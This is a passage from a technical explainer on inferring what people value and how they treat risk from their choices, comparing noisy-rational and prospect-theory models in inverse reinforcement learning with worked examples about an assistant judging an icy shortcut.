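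With the original form, an assistant that records arrival times to the minute would therefore value a route differently from one that rounds them to five minutes, which is a strong practical reason to prefer the cumulative form. Peterson and colleagues found that the cumulative form also predicted better when data were scarce, although the original form did slightly better on their full dataset.

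### One set of parameters or one for each person

People differ enough that population averages can mislead. Some people braced against Lin and colleagues' robot whatever the odds of a push, and one of them explained that they trusted themselves more than the robot. No average weighting curve would predict the choices of both this person and someone who braced only when a push was likely.

A few choices rarely determine a person's parameters. Lin and colleagues fitted a four-parameter model to each participant. Two participants behaved much alike, bracing on roughly one trial in ten when a push was unlikely and on most trials when it was likely. Yet their fitted probability-weighting curves converted a 10% chance to 1% for one and 33% for the other. Differences in the other parameters, mainly in how reliably each person chose, offset this difference. For the participants who always braced,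 the estimated cost of effort fell to the lowest value allowed, where almost any weighting curve predicts the same behaviour.

A compromise is to start from the population and move towards the individual as evidence accumulates. Suppose γ averages 0.61 across people with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that one person's choices suggest 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4. If both distributions are roughly normal, the best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

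(0.61 / 0.2² + 1.0 / 0.4²) / (1 / 0.2² + 1 / 0.4²) = 0.69

The estimate moves only a fifth of the way towards the person's own figure. With four times as many choices, the standard error would halve to 0.2 and the estimate would move halfway, to about 0.8.

Peterson and colleagues did something similar when they fitted models to the whole group and then adjusted them to each participant. On choices held back for testing, the average squared error was 0.063 for prospect theory and 0.058 for their mixture. A designer can also reduce the number of parameters. If a task involves only gains, λ, η and δ don't need to be estimated. If it involves losses, using one exponent for both α and η, as in the 1992 medians, removes one parameter.

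When there are too few human choices to fit even a population-level model, simulated choices can help. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes neural networks trained first on choices generated by psychological theories and then on a small set of real decisions. These networks predicted people's choices better than earlier methods on two standard datasets. The real decisions can correct the theory only in the kinds of situation they cover, so a network may still follow the theory for a risk that nobody in the real data faced.

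## Separating what a person values from how they treat risk

An assistant that doesn't know a person's reward has to estimate it from the same choices that reveal their risk attitudes, and sometimes no number of choices is enough to tell the two apart. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its value. The harm of a fall on the icy shortcut is not identifiable if the odds are the same on every trip the assistant observes.

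### Four explanations for the same trips

Suppose someone takes the shortcut, at the original 5% chance of a fall, on 70% of days. To keep the arithmetic short, let the value function be straight (α = η = 1) and leave the 95% undistorted. The value of the shortcut is then

V = 0.95 × 10 − λ × w⁻(0.05) × c

Under the softmax, a 70% share means β × V = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. This single equation has four unknowns, and each row of the table satisfies it.

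| Explanation | β | λ | Weight of the 5% chance | Inferred c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger harm | 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 156 |
| Stronger loss aversion | 0.5 | 2.25 | 5% | 69 |
| Overweighted odds | 0.5 | 1 | 11% | 70 |
| More noise | 0.1 | 1 | 5% | 21 |

Observing more trips would only make the 70% more precise. Trips on icier or drier days would help isolate the weighting curve, but λ and c would still appear only as a product. To separate them, the assistant needs to observe a choice between risking the fall and accepting some other loss.

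### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that more data from more situations, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, would not pick out the right row. The paper imagines an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to split this behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, meaning any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits, because one possible planner always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward is.

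To formalise the preference for simplicity, they measure an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations always come out close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and makes the worst choice every time.

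Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three absurd explanations are short because each adds only a few lines to a program that does this. A realistic explanation must also record how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic explanation longer than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture with informal support.

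Their result about opposite rewards does not depend on that conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The softmax gives a simple example, because

exp(β × R) = exp((−β) × (−R))

Someone with β = 0.5 who hates falling behaves exactly like someone with β = −0.5 who loves it. Modellers rule out the second person by requiring β to be zero or more. This assumption is sensible, but no record of choices could confirm it.

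Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a plausible goal. One way to supply them is to choose a noisy-rational or risk-aware model, since each allows only a narrow family of planners. A less restrictive option is to start with a planner close to noisy rationality and let data adjust it, as in attempts to learn biases with neural networks. The assumptions could also come from people's judgments of each other's mistakes, which often agree and so must rest on shared assumptions.

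An observer could also look at how a decision comes about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he is ahead. She calls either way, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, an observer who knew what each variable stood for could read her code to find out which reward she had. If she were human, the observer could watch a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, and assume that she then played for what she wanted.

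The theorem implies that a good fit cannot justify the assumptions that make goal inference possible. One of those assumptions is that λ is a bias, which Sugden disputes. The theorem doesn't show that goal inference is hopeless, because it covers every conceivable planner, including implausible ones.

### Estimating both from behaviour

Researchers who estimate risk attitudes from behaviour make the problem solvable by fixing part of it in advance. Singh and colleagues assume that a person considers a set of possible odds and judges each action by its expected cost under the worst odds in that set. The person is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true odds, and judges each action by its worst outcome if the set contains all possible odds.

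In the simpler version of the method, the observer knows how bad each outcome is and infers only the set of odds. The observer starts with all possible odds, and each observed action rules some out. In a simulation with three outcomes, about 20 observed situations were enough to recover the set closely.

In the harder version, the observer doesn't know the costs. It assumes that cost is a weighted sum of features it can measure, with weights that add up to 1. Behaviour depends on the weights and the odds only through their products, so the method estimates the products first. Suppose a person acts as though a fall had a 20% chance, and gives pain a weight of 0.7 and delay a weight of 0.3:

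| | Pain | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| No fall | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

Summing each row recovers the odds, and summing each column recovers the weights. Real estimates may not factor this way, because the method does not require the table to be a product of odds and weights. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the weights are similar at each corner of the estimated set. In a simulation with three features and 200 observed actions, the estimates clustered near the true weights.

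Singh and colleagues also tested a version with softmax noise on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The car chose a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. A minute of driving from each person was enough to reproduce styles ranging from risk-neutral to very cautious. The method also predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible. However, they assume that people know which manoeuvres are possible but not how likely each one is. Pessimistic odds could therefore reflect either caution or a mistaken belief about the other driver.

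Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the value function of prospect theory. In their experiments, the observer knows the rewards, the odds and β, and the reference point is zero. The observer estimates an exponent and a multiplier for gains and another pair for losses. The model leaves out probability weighting. At each step, the person applies the value function to the difference between what happens and what they had expected.

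The model was fitted to 1,000 simulated paths from each of five kinds of agent moving on a grid with rewards and penalties. The fitted agents' choice probabilities differed from the true ones by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average. Accurate predictions don't show that the fitted parameters are right, and the method cannot identify all four. The model sets an action's value at the level where felt gains and felt losses cancel out on average. Doubling both multipliers doubles the felt gains and losses, so that level and every choice stay the same. Behaviour can therefore reveal the ratio of the multipliers, which measures loss aversion, but not their individual sizes.

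Lazzati and Metelli point out that an observer might need to infer the utility function, the reward, or both. They solve the problem for a known reward and treat it as a step towards learning both. They assume that the person maximises the expected utility of total reward without error, and look for every utility function under which the observed behaviour would be the best available. One algorithm tests a proposed utility function by computing how much expected utility the person would have lost by acting as they did. The function is compatible if the loss is close to zero. A second algorithm searches for a compatible function.

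In a single task, many functions are usually compatible with a person's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can matter even for someone who only wants to imitate the person in the same task, because behaviour that is almost optimal under one compatible function can be much worse than optimal under another.

Observing someone's choices in several tasks reduces the ambiguity. If they take a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130, and the utility of nothing is zero, u($100) must be at least 0.8 times u($130). If they switch to the gamble when its chance rises to 90%, u($100) is at most 0.9 times u($130). Testing more odds narrows the range further, and testing other sure amounts fills in the rest of the utility curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in tasks with at least three states, two actions and two steps, only one utility function remains if the observer sees all the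 best ways to act under every possible set of odds and rewards. No real observer could see that much, and the theorem does not establish how many tasks would be enough in practice.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that watching someone do many tasks does not necessarily help. This is consistent with Lazzati and Metelli's result because they assume that the reward is known and the person makes no errors, which rules out nearly all of the planners behind Armstrong and Mindermann's finding.

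| Method | Assumed known | Recovered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, known costs | Cost of each outcome | Set of odds behind the person's caution | Loss aversion, noise |
| Singh and colleagues, unknown costs | Features that make up the cost | Weights of the features and the set of odds | Loss aversion |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Rewards, odds, reference point, β | Curvature and loss aversion | Probability weighting |
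| Lazzati and Metelli | Rewards, and odds or a way to sample them | Utility of total reward | Probability weighting, reference point, noise |

Only the version with unknown costs estimates what the person wants. The others measure risk attitudes in a task where the observer already knows the reward. An assistant could still use them by first measuring someone's risk attitudes with known payoffs, such as money, and then holding those attitudes fixed while it infers an unknown reward. This works only to the extent that people treat risk the same way in both settings.

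### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

Noise can also make risk aversion harder to estimate, because a softmax over curved utilities approaches random choice as risk aversion rises. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that two levels of risk aversion can then fit the same choice probabilities.

Their example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. The utility function is the same as in the earlier $8 example, x^(1−r) / (1−r), with risk aversion now written r. A person with r below 0.19 prefers the gamble, and anyone with a higher r prefers the $5. At r = 0.5, the gamble has an expected utility of 3.35 and the $5 has a utility of 4.47. At r = 1.15, these utilities are −6.36 and −5.24. The gap is 1.12 in both cases, so a softmax with β = 1 gives the same choice probabilities for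 both values of r.

| Risk aversion r | Chance of gambling, softmax over utility | Chance of gambling, noise in r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0% | 54.7% |
| 0.5 | 24.5% | 42.3% |
| 0.75 | 22.0% | 36.4% |
| 1.15 | 24.5% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 39.4% | 5.7% |

An analyst who sees someone gamble 24.5% of the time cannot tell from this question whether r is 0.5 or 1.15. A question with a sure amount of $3 can separate the two values, because the model predicts that the person will gamble 47% of the time if r is 0.5 and 33% if r is 1.15. It would still take about 70 answers to favour one value over the other by 20 to 1.

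Very cautious people cause a different problem. With β fixed, the predicted chance of gambling never falls below 22%, a minimum it reaches at r = 0.75. The best-fitting r for someone who gambles only 10% of the time is therefore 0.75, however risk-averse they really are. If β can vary, the model can predict 10%, but then many combinations of r and β fit. Larger stakes make the problem worse, because the turning point falls from 0.75 towards 0.19 as all the payoffs grow in proportion with β unchanged.

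Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the noise to r instead of to the utilities, so that the person's risk aversion varies slightly from one choice to the next. With a standard amount of noise, the chance of gambling then falls steadily as r rises, as the last column of the table shows. When they fitted both versions to the choices of 253 people, the estimated average risk aversion was 0.66 with the softmax and 0.75 with noise in r. Among the most cautious people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

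The alternative model makes no allowance for some mistakes, which is a drawback for goal inference. A person with any value of r would prefer a certain $130 to a certain $100, so the model assigns zero probability to someone picking the $100 by mistake. One such slip would rule out every value of r, so an analyst who uses this model needs to add a small chance of random error.

### Which questions to ask, and in what order

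An assistant that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for informative choices to come up. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) proposes designing new tasks for a person to narrow down their attitude to risk. The same idea works for the walk to work, where the assistant should start with questions that involve no risk, so that fewer unknowns could explain each later answer.

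The assistant first asks how much longer a walk the person would accept to avoid a fall that was otherwise certain. Probability weighting plays no part because nothing is uncertain. Both options are losses, so if t is the longest walk they would accept,

λ × t^η = λ × c^η, which gives t = c

The two people behave identically on the shortcut, but the person with c = 37 and the standard risk attitudes answers 37 minutes, while the person with the bad hip answers 190 minutes.

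The answer depends on how the question is worded. If the assistant asks how many minutes saved would make up for a fall that is certain to happen, the person weighs a gain against a loss, and λ no longer cancels. At Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the first person would ask for 93 minutes, and an assistant that took this as c would estimate the harm at two and a half times its true size.

People can also make errors in riskless answers, as they did when they misjudged the average contents of 100 boxes in the experiment. Few people have had to trade minutes against a fall that is certain to happen, so an assistant might also ask about several milder harms and check that the answers are consistent. Treating these trades as the truth about what a person values is also a normative assumption, but it is easier to defend than most because the person doesn't have to judge any odds.

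In all of these questions, the assistant should look for the point where the person switches from one option to the other. If they would walk an extra 20 minutes but not 60, it can ask about 40. β has no effect at the switching point, just as it had none for the even split between the routes. Using the switching point also avoids the double solution that Apesteguia and Ballester found, because a person with r = 0.5 switches from the gamble to the sure money at $2.80, while one with r = 1.15 switches at $1.37.

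Next, the assistant keeps the outcomes fixed and varies the odds. It asks how long a detour the person would accept to avoid a 30%, 5% or 1% chance of the same fall, and λ again cancels.

| Question | c = 37, standard risk attitudes | c = 190, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Longest detour to avoid a certain fall | 37 minutes | 190 minutes |
| To avoid a 30% chance of a fall | 10 minutes | 57 minutes |
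| To avoid a 5% chance | 3.1 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| To avoid a 1% chance | 0.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Minutes early needed to accept an even chance of being 10 minutes late | 27 minutes | 10 minutes |

Dividing each answer by the first one shows how much weight the person gives to the odds. For the risk-neutral person, the results are exactly 30%, 5% and 1%. For the other person, they are about 28%, 8% and 2.6%. The assistant therefore learns almost nothing about distortion from the 30% question, and more from questions about smaller chances.

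These ratios still mix probability weighting with the curve of the value function. The model's actual weight for the 5% chance is 11%, not 8%. In principle, the assistant could measure the curve with coin flips between delays. Suppose the person is indifferent between a flip for a delay of 5 or 30 minutes and a flip for 12 or 20. The assistant changes the 20 to 30 and asks what the 30 in the first flip must become for the person to be indifferent again. The odds are the same in both questions, so their weights cancel. A person with a straight value function answers 40 minutes, and one with η = 0.88 answers 40.4. Hardly anyone could answer that precisely, so the assistant will usually have to take η from earlier studies or treat the curve as straight.

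Worry can also look like overweighted odds. Someone who frets along an icy path suffers even if they never fall, and that suffering belongs in their reward. A much rarer risk can help tell the two apart. If the chance of a fall is one in 1,000, the standard weighting curve predicts that the person who overweights the odds would accept a detour of about 10 seconds. Someone whose worry is as bad as losing two minutes would accept a detour of at least two minutes, however small the chance.

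To measure loss aversion next, the assistant needs a question that sets gains against losses. It can offer a route with an even chance of arriving 10 minutes late or some number of minutes early, and ask how early would be enough to make the route acceptable. A person with the standard parameters would say about 27 minutes. Dividing by 10 gives a rough λ of 2.7, and correcting for the curve and the weights lowers it to 2.25. Even odds suit this question because they give gains and losses nearly equal weights, 42% and 45%.

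The last unknown is β, which the assistant can estimate by repeating questions that have a clear but not overwhelming answer. Suppose it asks the first person several times, on different days, to choose between a 12-minute detour and a 30% chance of a fall. The values are −20.0 and −17.7, so going direct is better by 2.3. If the person goes direct eight times out of ten, then

β = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 2.3 = 0.6

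Ten answers leave a wide range, from about 0 to 1.2. Forty answers split in the same proportions would narrow it to between 0.3 and 0.9. People who remember their previous answer will seem more reliable than they are, so it helps to space out the repeated questions and change the details slightly.

The assistant can now test the model against the trips it observed at the start. Given the first person's answers, the model predicts an even split between the shortcut and the usual route. If the person had hardly ever taken the shortcut, either some answers would be wrong or the person would treat risk differently on the path than in the questions.

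## What a wrong model costs in the inferred goal

Every behavioural model is wrong somewhere, and a designer needs to know how much that error affects the inferred reward. Researchers mostly study this with simulated people, because nobody can observe a real person's true reward. They pick a reward, simulate the choices of a person with that reward and some bias, and see what reward an observer with a different behavioural model infers.

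### Robots among pedestrians

Tung and colleagues compared the two models directly. Their simulated robot moved through corridors, doorways and open spaces, and could take one of seven actions in each scene, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated the pedestrians' reactions to each action 50 times. The true reward was a weighted sum of five measurements from each run: 0.10 for distance from the nearest pedestrian, −0.20 for making pedestrians change course, 0.30 for progress towards the goal, 0.05 for a smooth path and −0.25 for collisions.

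Simulated users with this reward then compared pairs of actions. One type of user went by expected reward, and the other two followed prospect theory:

| Simulated user | α and η | λ | γ | δ | Impact of a loss with a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's estimates | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 | 0.69 | about 9 times as large |
| Strong risk attitudes | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 21 times as large |

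The last column, which leaves out the curve of the value function, shows why the choice of model could matter for a robot. The most risk-sensitive users weigh a mishap in 2% of runs about as heavily as the first type would weigh a mishap in 40% of runs.

One learner estimated only the five weights, assuming that users choose by expected reward. The other estimated the weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. Tung and colleagues scored both by *action regret*, the value lost in a new scene when the learner, rather than the user, picks the action. With both types of risk-sensitive user, the risk-aware learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the first learner's stayed higher. With users who chose by expected reward, the first learner had the lower regret, probably because the extra parameters take data to estimate.

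The users in this experiment were simulated. The risk-sensitive ones chose by the same formula that the risk-aware learner fitted, so the results show how much worse a learner does with the wrong model if people follow prospect theory exactly. Action regret also falls whenever a learner picks what the user would have picked, which it can do with the wrong weights because a harsher penalty for collisions and stronger loss aversion have similar effects. Tung and colleagues don't report how close the learned weights came to the true ones.

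### Worse than no inference

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) covered more kinds of bias. They simulated people who err at random and people with seven systematic biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and a form of loss aversion. Most tests used 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible rewards.

The error measure was *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward, averaged over many cases. An observer who starts with 64 equally likely rewards and learns nothing scores ln 64 = 4.16, so an observer with a higher score would have done better by ignoring the evidence. Observers who treated systematically biased people as noisy-rational sometimes scored above 4.16, while observers with the correct model scored far lower.

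The icy shortcut shows how this can happen. Suppose, as before, that the assistant starts with even odds that a fall is as bad as losing 50 or 250 minutes, sets β to 0.5 and sees one trip. Averaged over both values of c and both routes the person might take, the log loss is:

| Assistant | People are risk-neutral | People have the standard risk attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | 0.32 | 1.24 |
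| Risk-aware | 1.32 | 0.58 |
| Ignores the trip | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Either assistant does worse with the wrong model than with no inference. The risk-aware assistant's loss comes mainly from risk-neutral people with c = 250 who take the shortcut. They take it 18% of the time, but the risk-aware model predicts that people with c = 250 almost never will, so when the assistant sees someone take it, it becomes nearly certain that c is 50.

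Chan and colleagues also found that the model need not be exact. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameters still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness helped, such as when the observer assumed that people discount the future heavily but they actually planned only a few steps ahead.

Mild risk-aware parameters also limit the error in the shortcut example, whichever way the model is wrong. With λ = 1.5, γ = δ = 0.8 and a straight value function, an even split between the routes gives c = 70. That is too high for the person whose c is 37, but much closer than the noisy-rational estimate of 190. It is too low for the person with the bad hip, whose c is 190, but closer than the full-strength risk-aware estimate of 37.

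### Biased people can reveal more

The same paper reports that a biased person's goals can be easier to infer than a rational person's, if the observer has the right model. In a simulated merging task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so their driving revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Identifying which of four rewards a driver had took 1.39 units of information, and an observer gained 0.70 from watching the three-step drivers but only 0.004 from watching the seven-step drivers.

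Random error can help for a related reason. A perfectly reliable person always takes the better option, however small the difference, but a noisy person takes it more often when the difference is larger, so the observer can estimate how large the difference is.

In the random worlds, every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that made people's behaviour more informative than rational behaviour. But that bias included only half of the theory. It turned a gain r into ln(1 + r) and a loss r into −λ × ln(1 + |r|), but left the probabilities unchanged. Someone with this bias behaves exactly like a rational person with a different reward, so it is not very surprising that their behaviour was no more informative.

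The two most informative biases both distorted the odds. Optimism ranked first, followed by a setting that pushed all probabilities towards each other, so that a 5% chance counted as 43%. In prospect theory, a 5% chance counts as only 11% to 13%, but the result still suggests that a version with probability weighting might have done better.

### Learning β instead of assuming it

Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 when they tested the noisy-rational model in the random worlds. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* shows why that matters and describes a way to estimate β from people's choices. The researcher first tells people which reward to pursue and finds the β that best explains what they choose. The observer then uses this β to infer unknown rewards. In the simulations, 20 answers about four known rewards were enough for a useful estimate.

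A learned β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists. For short-sighted people, the best β was nearly the same whatever their reward, so an estimate from one task carried over to another. For optimists, the best β varied with the reward, and under extreme optimism no candidate reward gave a good fit with any β. The study did not test prospect theory. Optimism is the closest bias it tested, since it also distorts the odds, so the result is not encouraging for using a learned β to handle probability weighting.

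Overestimating β does the most harm, because an assistant that assumes a high β can practically rule out the true reward after a single mistake by the person. If the true reward of a person's choice falls short of the best available by some gap, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × gap). For a risk-neutral person with c = 50, refusing the shortcut gives up 7 minutes. One refusal gives the true reward a likelihood of at most 0.50 at β = 0.1, but only 0.03 at β = 0.5 and 0.0009 at β = 1.

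Lowering β would have helped the noisy-rational assistant in the log-loss table. For people with the standard risk attitudes, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the assistant's loss from 1.24 to 0.66, slightly better than ignoring the trip. But this only delays the error. If someone with c = 50 takes the usual route on seven trips out of ten, the assistant with β = 0.1 still ends up favouring c = 250 by 12 to 1.

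Underestimating β can mislead the assistant even when people never err. The paper argues that it is harmless in that case, because the true reward still fits their choices best, but a wrong reward can sometimes fit better. Suppose a perfectly reliable person with c = 50 always takes the shortcut. At β = 0.5, the modelled probability of taking it on each trip is 97.1% if c is 50 and 99.1% if c is 0. After 100 trips, the assistant favours c = 0, meaning that the person doesn't mind falling, by 8 to 1. Underestimating β is still safer than overestimating it, because an overestimate can do as much damage in one trip as the underestimate did here in 100.

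The method also worked in a small study with seven people, who played a navigation game with slippery controls. A learned β improved inference from their demonstrations, but it made little difference when they compared two routes, because they did that almost perfectly anyway. Learning a separate β for each kind of feedback therefore seems best. The main practical difficulty is calibration, which requires people to pursue someone else's goal as they would their own.

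### Which errors the noisy-rational model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mismatches between the assumed model and people's actual behavior are harmless. They assume unlimited data and count a mismatch as harmless if the inferred reward makes the same policies optimal as the true one. A reward inferred with the noisy-rational model meets this standard if people take every action some of the time and take the best action most often. If the best action might not be the one people take most often, the result is not guaranteed.

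This condition allows many kinds of error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an AI Alignment Forum summary of the paper with the same title, gives the example of someone who usually picks the best action and otherwise picks completely at random. The errors don't follow a softmax, but the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies. But a person who usually takes $100 over an 80% chance of $130 breaks the condition if reward is dollars. Errors are therefore harmful exactly when the noisy-rational model cannot represent the person's choices.

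A designer may also want the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, including those that aren't optimal. Then the model can be wrong only about β, because a wrong β changes the scale of the reward but not the ranking.

This is compatible with the finding that a high β does so much harm, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward whose scale is free to change. It also covers only the situation in which the observer collected the data. In the earlier example of someone who takes the shortcut on 70% of days, β = 0.5 gave c = 156 and β = 0.1 gave c = 21. Both values of c correctly imply that the shortcut is better at the original odds. On the frosty day, with a 30% chance of a fall, only c = 156 would justify a 20-minute detour.

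### How far a small error can spread

Improving a model of human choice does not always improve the reward inferred with it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and give a condition under which the inferred reward does improve with the model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones.

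The negative theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. However small a divergence from the model we allow, some way of behaving stays within that limit in every situation and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, yet leads to a squared error in the inferred reward that is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts except in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist, which seems right, since their bias would have to match the data set.

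The positive theorem bounds the squared error in the reward parameters:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / k) × D

Here D is the average divergence at the true reward, over the situations the person gets into. The theorem requires *strong log-concavity*: as θ changes, the logarithm of each choice probability must curve downwards, with a curvature of at least k. Hong and colleagues require this of the person's real behaviour too. With unlimited data, however, a short argument needs it only for the assumed model, which a designer can check:

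1. The inferred θ is the one with the highest average log-likelihood.
2. Because of the curvature, moving from there to the true θ lowers the average log-likelihood by at least k/2 times the squared distance.
3. The drop equals the divergence at the true θ minus the divergence at the inferred θ. Divergence is never negative, so the drop is at most D.

The bound can be very loose. For the person with c = 37 who splits their trips evenly, the noisy-rational model with β = 0.5 predicts that they take the shortcut 98% of the time, which gives D = 1.24. Between c = 37 and c = 190, k is only about 0.000013, because almost everyone with a low c takes the shortcut and their choices hardly depend on c. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most about 440 minutes, while the actual error is 153 minutes. Since the theorem bounds the squared error, halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting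 the divergence to a quarter.

Log-concavity fails when an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The risk-aware model can also violate log-concavity. With η = 0.88, the harm a person feels grows more and more slowly as c increases, so for large c the log-probability of taking the shortcut curves upwards. Setting η to 1 restores log-concavity for the shortcut.

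In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the person became more accurate. They simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was. It started with a model of near-perfect play, and its estimate improved as the researchers mixed in more of the players' real behaviour. These results are encouraging, but the reward was a single number, and mixing in the true behaviour moves a model straight towards the truth, which adding loss aversion may not do.

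In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure error with a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They object to using the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance of that kind, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. A tiny reward and its opposite are close together, though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

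By this measure, no behavioural model whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small error, even if people deviate from it only slightly. This is because people who are nearly indifferent between two options choose almost the same way whichever one they prefer. At β = 0.5, a person who prefers A to B by 0.02 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers B by the same amount chooses A 49.75% of the time. A slight mismatch between the model and the person's behaviour is enough to confuse the two preferences. If the differences are that small, acting on the wrong preference does little harm, so the result is less alarming in practice than it sounds.

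Their theorem about misjudged odds is more worrying for choices under risk, because an arbitrarily small error in the assumed probabilities can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. For example, suppose the assistant doesn't know the value of a safe trip on the shortcut either. A value of 10 with c = 50 makes the shortcut worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. A value of 1,000 with c = 18,860 also makes it worth 7. The two rewards give identical behaviour at a 5% chance of a fall. At 5.1%, the first still makes the shortcut worth 6.9, while the second makes it worth −13.

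Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, and in this example it does. If the assistant knows that saving 10 minutes is worth 10 minutes, an even split at 5% gives c = 190, and mistakenly assuming 6% gives c = 157, so the error is roughly proportional to the mistake about the odds. A prospect-theory decision weight of 11% in place of 5% is a much larger mismatch, and no restriction of this kind would make it harmless.

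### Learning the bias from data

Nobody knows all of people's biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them with a neural network. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they trained a network to imitate how simulated people plan, then searched for the rewards that best explained those people's behaviour. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks with known rewards. In the other, they started with a near-perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the person. Both versions also relied on the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

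Learning the planner could lead to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that systems will need a mixture of data and known biases for the foreseeable future. A risk-aware model whose parameters come from data is one such mixture.

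In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah was more sympathetic to noisy rationality than the paper had been. He said a usable model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the softmax is a natural way to do both. His reservation was that the model has to treat systematic mistakes as if they happened by chance, like a coin that comes up tails every time. For example, if a risk-neutral person has c = 50 and β = 0.5, the chance that they refuse the shortcut on exactly seven trips out of ten is about two in a billion. The observer therefore infers a larger c.

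### Why the findings differ

The studies that favour noisy rationality mostly involve people whose errors are random, or whose biases resemble random error once β is low enough. The harm appears when people repeat the same mistake, and it also depends heavily on β. Chan and colleagues gave their observers a high fixed β, so some of the harm they found probably came from overconfidence, and a learned β would have reduced it.

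The same inference can also score badly on one measure and well on another. Log loss is high when an assistant is confident and wrong, even if the error affects no decision, while regret rises only when the assistant makes a bad decision. An assistant that is 97% sure that c is 250 when it is really 50 has a log loss of 3.4. If it then has to choose between a one-minute detour and a 30% chance of a fall, it correctly takes the detour, so its regret is zero.

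Regret therefore depends heavily on the choices in the test, just as the inflated c of 190 worked at one level of risk but not at others. Hong and colleagues avoid using regret as a measure because some new environment will always magnify a small error in the reward. Tung and colleagues tested their learners on new scenes, but those scenes came from the same simulator and had the same kinds of encounter.

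The theorems concern only what an observer can guarantee, so a model without a guarantee may still do well with most people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that such work aims to find out how much of the mismatch a designer must remove for the inferences to become accurate. None of these studies gives that amount for attitudes to risk.

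### Choosing a model and noticing a wrong one

The evidence does support a rough rule for choosing:

1. Give people some choices with known rewards and odds like those the system will face. If they usually choose the option with the highest expected reward, use the noisy-rational model. Learn β separately for each kind of feedback, and guess low if in doubt.
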